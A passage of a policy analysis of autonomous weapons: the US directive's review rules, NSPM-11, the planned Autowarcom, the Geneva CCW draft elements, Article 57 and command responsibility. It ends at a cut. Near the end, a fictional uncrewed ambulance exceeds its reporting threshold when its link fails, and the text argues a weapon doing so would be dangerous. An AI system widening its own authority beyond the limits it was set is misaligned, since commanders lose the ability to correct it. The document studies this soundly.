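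The directive classes a weapon system as semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, puts the selected ones in order and times the shot, provided an operator selects what to engage. Missiles that lock on to a target after launch also qualify, but only if the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Without such tactics, the missile might hit another tank near the one the crew chose, because it may be unable to distinguish between them.

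Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how the force intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. The article concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone helps make it autonomous.

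That is sensible, because a force can make a capable weapon safer by restricting it. But if the restriction is a software setting, the drone's category can change without any visible change to the drone. The directive partly deals with this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, and by requiring combatant commanders to get approval before adding a mode that needs review.

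### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon that the directive does not exempt must pass one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it at the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second.

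At the first review, the officials check that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend, and to stop or ask an operator for further input if it can't. They also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, the officials look at results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and check that somebody will monitor changes that could make the weapon fail.

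An approval covers particular uses of a weapon. The weapon needs both reviews again if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. For instance, approval to attack radar stations in a desert would presumably not extend to attacking trucks in a city.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior reviews:

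- Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very large.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers.

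The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. Automatic modes like those of Patriot and Aegis belong in the second group. The exemption suits attacks that leave no time to approve each shot. But an aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a crew inside, so the limit offers little protection to airmen like those Patriot killed in 2003. The exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and must meet the standard of human judgement.

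The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define what counts as urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the reviews, so someone who used the weapon carelessly would still be breaking the rules.

The 2023 edition changed the process more than the substance. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, a working group to advise officials and a set of ethical principles, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change".

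The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four projects told the auditors their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

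These officials may not have broken the directive, since the ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Staffing is more worrying. By February, the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### What the standard leaves open

The Department of Defense's glossary does not define "commander" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could be the captain of a missile battery or the four-star officer in charge of US forces in the Middle East. It is also unclear whether both the commander and the operator must judge every attack, or whether one can do so for the other.

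The standard also leaves open how specific the judgement must be. Jamming can force drone crews to use orders such as "attack any military truck on this stretch of road during the next half hour". The wording could mean that "appropriate" judgement requires a decision on each target, in which case such an order would not meet the standard, or that it requires only sensible limits for the attack as a whole, in which case the order might meet it.

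The United States defended this vagueness in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, arguing that the right level of human judgement varies with the circumstances, according to Just Security. This is a reasonable argument against a single rule for every weapon, because nobody could personally identify each target in a large missile attack or from an F-16 above cloud.

But a flexible standard still needs specific requirements for each weapon. Otherwise officials could claim to meet it just by having somebody at the console, as they could with the Army's "positive human control" over Patriot. The senior reviewers could supply these requirements, because they must consider how people will plan and carry out attacks with the weapon. They could record, for example, that a battalion commander must approve each search area and that an operator must be able to stop the attack. The directive does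 not require them to be that specific or to publish their decisions.

The standard also does little about bad information given to the people who choose the target, because it concerns only the weapon's part in an attack. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a site that planners had selected, so under these definitions they would at most be semi-autonomous weapons. Such a missile could meet every requirement of the directive and still destroy a school if the planners had bad information.

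### The order to revise it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The stated purposes are to keep up with AI and ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions or specify which attacks a machine may carry out. It also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment, which the Pentagon could cite to justify lighter reviews.

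Two of the memorandum's definitions affect who holds authority. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so software cannot be part of it, however much it influences the officers who are. It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the 2023 directive's requirement for an operator-supervised weapon, which an operator must be able to stop before it does unacceptable damage. A force could arguably satisfy the memorandum by correcting the software after a bad strike, so replacing the directive's test with this newer one would be a mistake.

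The deadline for the revision passed on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the department's directive. Without a new public text, nobody outside the government can tell what has changed or whether the update is late. The Pentagon released both earlier editions, but the memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

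The US military's revised targeting doctrine gives a better idea of the Pentagon's plans. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without publishing it, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on its contents. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

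A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The 2023 directive does not require either. It allows autonomous weapons that pass a review and exempts some defensive ones from that review, so the Pentagon could change the practice the official described without violating its own policy.

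A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Deputy Secretary can waive the directive's reviews but could not waive a statute's requirements unless Congress had allowed it.

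### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that chooses targets and sends drones to attack them would therefore be exempt if it did not count as part of a weapon system.

CSIS wants the revised directive to settle this by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or as software directing many munitions. The strongest reason is that the existing definition already depends on what the system does. If software assigns a target to a drone and no person reviews the choice, a machine has selected that target, even if the drone only carries out the assignment. Without such a rule, a force might examine each drone separately, find that none selects targets, and overlook the software that selects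 targets for them.

The 2023 directive may already cover a drone that takes its targets from software. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected, and an operator must be a person, so this drone does not fit that category. A reviewer could reasonably treat the drone and the software together as one autonomous weapon, but that depends on how the reviewer reads "weapon system", a term for which the directive refers to a separate Pentagon dictionary. It would be better for the directive to address this case explicitly than to leave it to inference.

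CSIS's proposal becomes less convincing when it goes further and includes any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If every such program needed two senior reviews, and new ones after each substantial change to its algorithms, officials would either hold up useful software for months or approve it without examining it closely. The rule might well delay the experiments with autonomy that CSIS wants the United States to begin sooner.

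CSIS also argues that NSPM-11 supports its view because the memorandum places accountability at every level of command. But the passage that refers to every level of command concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not targeting. The memorandum's requirement that AI systems be controllable supports CSIS's view better, because it applies to all AI systems and not just to weapons.

Just Security favors keeping the directive's existing structure and tightening its terms, above all "specific target group". An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select such a group without choosing each member. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and excludes a general class or type of target, such as any tank of a certain model.

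The article tests this definition with a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may look for tanks presumed to be from the formation, even within the area the brigade assigned to them. At 30 km/h a tank could have gone ten kilometres, and other tanks could have entered the area. Unless something has tracked the original tanks continuously, the drones can only search for tanks in general, which the directive does not accept as a specific group. The swarm would then have changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one after launch. A revised definition could prevent this by requiring the drones to turn back or contact an operator if the group breaks up.

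This approach is less disruptive than CSIS's, and commanders could apply it to weapons they already have. It does less to address software used in headquarters, though the article acknowledges that the war in Iran raised that problem. The article also asks the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out tasks would fit.

Neither proposal would have much effect on Maven or Lavender as officials and officers have described them. In both cases a person approved the strike, so the software did not "select and engage" by itself under either version of the definition. CSIS's broader wording would cover both systems, but it would also cover almost everything else.

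At a congressional hearing in September, Military Times reported, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to look beyond how autonomous a system is. He wanted them to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions suit targeting software much better. The Pentagon could treat software that assigns targets directly to weapons as part of the weapon, and require separate tests and records for software that only advises people. The rules for advisory software would fit naturally in the policy that NSPM-11 ordered on governing AI in national security systems generally.

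### A supplier's limits on use

NSPM-11 also addresses whether a company that sells AI to the military can restrict how the military uses it, which is the question behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The case for these rules is strong where a supplier could switch off a program during an operation, because a commander can't rely on a system that someone outside the chain of command can disable. The case is weaker where a company states before signing that its model is unsuitable for a certain use,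 since the company may know more than the military about how the model fails, and the military can buy another one. The memorandum doesn't clearly distinguish between these situations. A US appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

### Would the new command fight?

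On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, Peniston (2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Existing combatant commands include the headquarters that run American wars, so the term suggests that the new command would itself send drones into battle.

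Most of the evidence suggests that Autowarcom would be a supplier. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the command would build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them to the rest of the military. In a letter of 19 October, the two officials planning it, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that combatant commanders "must be able to wield them in combat" and that each theatre should build its own mix of systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* adds that commanders in the Pacific and Europe might choose different systems. Under this plan, a regional commander would keep the authority to use the drones.

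The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is less clear. Under a memo of 30 November, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is to build and sustain unmanned capabilities and "deliver persistent combat power". That phrase could mean supplying drones to commanders or using them against an enemy. A separate joint task force for autonomous warfare has a role in operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

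The command does not exist yet. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations. The President can establish the command and then notify Congress, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill provides for a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

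A command that only supplied drones could still influence whom they attack. It might decide which target profiles come with a drone, what the drone does when it loses its link, and which settings a unit can change. If the new command configured drones for the Pacific and a commander in Europe had to use them, that commander could end up like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, with authority to fire but dependent on criteria someone else had set.

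The directive currently makes the services responsible for designing and testing weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them only as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" while being a combatant command, so it could have both duties. That might speed up repairs when a unit reports a fault, but the people who promised to deliver the drones quickly would also help decide whether they were ready.

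## The Geneva draft rules and the level at which human control must sit

The US directive leaves open whether the commander or the operator must exercise judgement over an attack, and governments have not settled the question among themselves either. For more than ten years they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of experts from its 128 member states agreed on a set of non-binding elements for a possible new instrument. The elements call for control and human judgement, but states still disagree about whether careful planning before an attack can provide enough of either.

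### From the December draft to the September text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed five measures by which states should ensure this:

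- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Make sure that the people responsible for using a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the software from significantly changing the mission's parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
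- Be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or have it destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A headquarters could take most of these measures before launch. Even the fourth does not require anyone to watch the weapon, because a drone that switches itself off after half an hour would comply. So the December draft already let states rely mainly on planning, provided the plan was narrow enough.

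The draft also called for training, understandable controls, measures against automation bias, and a responsible "chain of human command and control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, responded to that phrase by insisting that such chains must always be human. The requirement matters because software that passes tasks from one headquarters to another could become part of the chain without anyone having decided that it should.

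In March 2026 Belgium warned delegates against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Many of the deletions came in the final week. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session.

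The group adopted its report on 4 September, or more exactly in the early hours of 5 September, since the chair had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost and puts much of the blame on Russia and the United States. Delegates gave their own accounts a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Together they suggest these main differences:

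| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, exercised "directly or indirectly" in Italy's summary |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | No reference |
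| Changes to the mission by the software | No significant ones without human intervention | Limits on them are missing, according to France |
| Modified weapons | A legal review of significant changes | Missing, according to France |
| Unlawful weapons | States should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them | Paragraph removed |

Türkiye was still interpreting a provision about mission parameters on the last evening, so the limit on changes to the mission was probably removed, or lost most of its content, that night. This is a serious loss for anyone who relies on planning, because a planner who approves a half-hour search of one road has little control if the software may extend the search.

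The final version also omits any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, all of which a July draft had included. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written by the International Committee of the Red Cross in August, had treated these requirements as a way of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Commanders must be able to predict what a weapon will classify as a tank before they can set sensible limits on where it may search for tanks.

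Limits on targets, duration, area and scale may have fared better. On 3 September the chair said that one provision in the text's part on the human role essentially followed the group's 2023 report, which asked states to set such limits "when necessary".

### When a person has chosen the target

The experts also had to agree on which weapons the elements cover. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair recorded that this depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or design purpose. A drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself would then presumably count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew approved every engagement.

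The text makes an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", much as the US directive does. The chair explained that the people "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" must have determined this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the system only a class of targets and it selects which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

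On this reading, the human who chooses the target can be either a planner at headquarters or the operator. The chair did not explain what happens if the group scatters before the weapons arrive, and the US directive is also unclear on this.

### Whom the law of war binds

The Geneva elements rest on an older rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if they expect excessive harm. A further clause requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it turns out to be unlawful, a duty also found in NATO doctrine, but it does not specify who must do this.

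The duties in Article 57 depend on what people do, not on their rank. A general who approves a list of targets is planning attacks, and so is a sergeant who chooses a road for a drone to search. Some governments thought this placed too heavy a burden on junior officers. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that the precautions bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, and that their decisions were to be judged on the information available to them at the time. It withdrew the reservation in 2005.

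The Swiss rule would have given the Geneva talks a clear answer about where control must sit. It has some merit, because a battalion commander has a staff, better intelligence and usually more time than a platoon leader. But a lieutenant who sent a drone into a village would have had no duty under Article 57 to find out who was there. Without the Swiss reservation, several people can have duties in the same attack, each for what they planned or decided.

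When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend it. That makes sense for a falling bomb, which nobody can recall. But it also means that nobody has the duty after the launch of a drone without a radio link, because nobody can stop it. A force could therefore escape the duty by buying such drones.

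Article 57 offers a partial remedy because it requires precautions in the choice of weapon. A crew that used a drone without a working link might break this rule if it could just as well have used one with a working link, and doing so would have reduced the danger to civilians.

It is harder to settle what counts as one "attack". Suppose a crew launches ten drones, which destroy ten vehicles over the next hour. If the launch is the attack, the crew decided on it and could check what was known about the area. If each strike is a separate attack, no person decided on any of the ten. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits both readings. A force that counts more strikes as one attack has to find out less about each target.

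The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. The ICRC regards the main precautions as customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has joined a treaty. Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that accepting the new elements did not mean accepting them as settled customary law, and that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has.

### The case for control through planning

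The Netherlands is closely associated with the view that people can control a weapon through planning. In 2015 two official Dutch advisory bodies published a report on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control. They distinguished the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from a "wider loop" in which people set the aims, approve targets, choose a weapon and plan its use. Their definition of an autonomous weapon assumed that nobody could stop the attack after launch, but they thought people could still keep meaningful control because they would decide whether and how to use the weapon.

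In a paper on NATO's targeting process the same year, Mark Roorda similarly argued that planners who match weapons to targets would consider an autonomous weapon alongside other options, and should choose it only if they expect a lawful result at that place and time. Ekelhof's work on the many people who control a NATO strike supports his description of how air forces operate.

The best argument for the wider loop is that planners often know more and have more time than operators. The F-16 pilot above the clouds could add almost nothing to what headquarters knew about the compound. A rule requiring human judgement at the last moment would give the decision to the person least able to make it well. In Kuwait in 2003, tighter classification criteria would probably have protected the Tornado better than a more attentive Patriot operator.

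Russia goes further, and told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law of war but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. It sees no convincing case for additional restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. They might, if they prove more precise than the weapons they replace. But a state that chooses its own form of control can choose a weak one, and outsiders would have no standard by which to object.

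### What planners cannot know

The F-16 comparison has an important flaw because the planners of that strike could study a particular compound, while the people who launch a drone to hunt for vehicles can study the road but not the target.

Circumstances can also change after someone activates a weapon. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that a combatant might surrender or be wounded before the weapon fires, and that the weapon may not be able to recognise the change (reproduced in Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*).

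The risk grows with search time and area, even when the plan is equally careful. Suppose that a road is clear of civilians at launch, and that civilian lorries which the software would mistake for military ones arrive at random, one every two hours on average. A drone that searches for 15 minutes has about a 12 per cent chance of meeting at least one. For a drone that searches for four hours, the chance is 86 per cent. If the search area had twice the traffic, the 15-minute figure would rise to 22 per cent.

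For this reason the critics want someone to be able to intervene. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) included "a potential for timely intervention" among its key elements of human control, along with predictable technology and accurate information for the user. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly thought that people might need to exert more control while the weapon is operating, to make up for shortcomings in its development or at the point of activation.

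A defender of the wider loop can reply that supervision often achieves little. A supervisor who sees only what the software displays will tend to agree with it, as happened with Patriot. Jamming can cut the link just when the supervisor needs it. Nobody can consider each interceptor separately when twenty missiles are approaching a ship.

These are good objections to requiring the same supervision everywhere, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose a more flexible set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part would prescribe the kind of human control the law requires for that use. They grade control on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose original runs from a person who studies a target before starting an attack to a program that attacks without human involvement.

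One such rule might be that if a weapon defends a warship on the open sea against missiles, a person must be able to veto its engagements. Another might be that if a drone looks for vehicles in a town, a person must approve each vehicle as a target. Writing these rules would be tedious, and states would argue over the wording. But the rules would give a commander much clearer guidance than "context-appropriate" does, and they would let people exercise most of their control during planning where the surroundings are simple.

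Türkiye put its interpretation on record just before the September text was adopted. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also considers that a weapon may act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

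Few of the critics ask for constant direct control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the level of control with the task, and Gisel said that the ICRC does not want to ban every weapon with some automation. In its statement, Türkiye therefore rejects a stronger demand than theirs, and does not say whether anyone must be able to intervene.

The two sides are also closer than their slogans suggest, because planners would set the limits on area, duration and targets. Most people on both sides might accept a weapon that briefly searches empty desert for radar vehicles. They disagree mainly about cases in which a good plan goes out of date before the weapon strikes, and about targets that critics would prohibit however good the plan is.

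### The limits the ICRC wants

In a 2020 joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the ICRC argued that no single kind of control is enough. According to Verdict's *ICRC*, the report combined limits on the weapon's targets and tasks, control of the surroundings (for example, using the weapon only where there are no civilians), and supervision by a user who can intervene. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for binding limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict.

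In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC asks for two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

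The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of how someone uses them, so their status can change between planning and attack in a way that a tank's does not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. If a planner puts the bus on a target list at noon, that decision may be out of date by the time a drone finds it.

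This restriction would have ruled out the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if the drone's software did choose the propane tanks. A petrol station can be a military target only through its use or intended use.

The proposals have weaknesses. They would let a drone select and destroy a lorry with ten soldiers inside, but not select and attack one soldier who had climbed out. The soldiers in the lorry are no less vulnerable, and they may be trying to surrender too. The ICRC can answer that a vehicle's identity is more stable than a person's status, so the rule would remove the worst cases. An enemy that moved its troops in civilian pickups would also gain some protection from autonomous weapons, though a force could still attack those pickups with weapons that a person directs.

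Even a target that is military by nature may have civilians or civilian objects around it. Gisel mentioned drones that search for enemy radars and might hit one mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. Software can also mistake something else for an object that is military by nature, as Patriot did when it labelled the Tornado a missile.

### When a commander answers for a crime

Suppose that an autonomous weapon attacks civilians and that a human who did the same thing deliberately would be a war criminal. Prosecutors might look to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to control their forces. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets several conditions for a military commander:

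- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to do so.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

Commanders can be held responsible for a crime they did not order or want. They answer for their own failure, but only if somebody else has committed a crime. Distance from the troops can count in a commander's favour. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose fighters had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do as a "remote commander".

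The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines poorly because software cannot commit a crime. It has no intentions, and a commander can't discipline it or hand it over to a prosecutor. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe concludes that any war crime committed with an autonomous weapon is the crime of the person who used it as a tool.

A different difficulty is that most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, a person must generally intend a consequence or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who thought there was a one in ten chance that a drone would target a civilian lorry probably would not meet that standard for the crime of attacking civilians. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for an unlawful attack on civilians,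 so the same decision could be a crime before one court but not another.

*Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, calls this an accountability gap. It lists the operator, the commander overseeing the mission and the weapon's developers among those who might be responsible. With so many people involved, each may be able to show that they lacked some essential knowledge. For example, the operator might not have known how the software classified lorries, the developer might not have known where the military would use it, and the commander might have relied on both.

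The gap narrows after the first mistake. A commander who receives reports that a drone has attacked two ambulances, and then orders more launches in the same town, knows much more than before. Command responsibility also applies normally if the operators are committing the crimes, for instance by deliberately sending drones into crowded markets while their commander ignores it. In both cases, holding the commander responsible depends on reports reaching them. The December draft would have required states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents, but France says the practical side of accountability still needs work.

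Under Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations even if no officer is convicted. This could help victims, though it gives individual commanders less reason to be careful than the threat of prosecution does.

Stop Killer Robots argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This is persuasive for a particular strike, since it is unfair to blame people for a choice they could neither foresee nor prevent. But somebody still decided to launch a weapon that nobody could control. A clear duty not to launch such weapons would give courts a human decision to judge, whatever the software did afterwards.

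### Two more years of talks

In November 2026 the CCW's member states met for their Seventh Review Conference and had to decide what to do with the September elements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single objection would have been enough to block it.

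The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to produce an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so states agreed to "develop" an instrument. The experts can recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

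A binding treaty on the September terms might have settled little, though the disappointment is understandable after more than ten years of talks. The treaty would have obliged states to exercise control and human judgement, but they could still have argued about whether a plan approved the day before was enough. The experts could make good use of two years by restoring the limit on what software may change during a mission and agreeing on when somebody must be able to stop it. The United States has suggested smaller groups for particular legal and technical questions, which could help with both.

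Supporters of stricter rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on negotiating an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where no state has a veto. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States and Russia never joined. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the autonomous weapons talks in the same way. A treaty without the major military powers could be stricter and clearer about who must control a weapon, but it would not bind the countries whose commanders are most likely to use autonomous weapons.

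## How to write an order that delegates authority to a machine

A commander who lets software choose targets will have to write the permission down, whatever the Geneva talks produce. The order has to specify which targets, where and until what time, whereas a treaty can simply require "control" or "judgement". Armies already give human subordinates limited freedom of this kind through mission command, and some researchers want to extend it to machines in much the same form. Others would start from the ordinary operation order and add limits that software can check. Both ideas are still proposals, so one has to judge them mostly by working through examples.

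### An ambulance with a commander's intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the commander give the machine a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, as in mission command. The paper argues that it is wrong to ask instead for "meaningful human control", which it takes to mean that an operator oversees the machine directly and can step in. That definition is stricter than what most critics in Geneva want. The paper's objections are that an enemy can jam the link direct oversight requires, and that waiting for the operator wastes the machine's speed.

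In this fictional example, the machine is not a weapon. An attack on an armoured vehicle leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander decides to move the soldier to the field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle that can plan its own route.

The vehicle's software offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the best hidden is steep and slow and might exhaust the vehicle's power. The commander picks the third, which runs partly under trees, and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

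On the way, the vehicle throws up more dust than expected, so the software slows it down to keep it hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so the vehicle carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails because it is in a radio dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it.

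Hepworth and colleagues compare this to what one would expect from a human team. The choice was probably right for an ambulance, because the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is 48 seconds on a 40-minute journey, and waiting at the tree for a signal could have killed the patient. But the commander's spoken order does not cover a lost link, and "notify me with a recommendation" does not specify whether the vehicle has to wait for an answer. The vehicle's fail-safe programming filled both gaps by giving it more freedom, so its programmers apparently decided that the vehicle should have more authority when it hears nothing from headquarters.

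The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a drone has permission to attack four vehicles, its link is jammed, and it attacks a fifth because that seems to serve the mission. The commander can approve the attack afterwards but cannot undo it. The jamming would also have increased the drone's authority just when nobody could correct it.

### Where a machine differs from a subordinate

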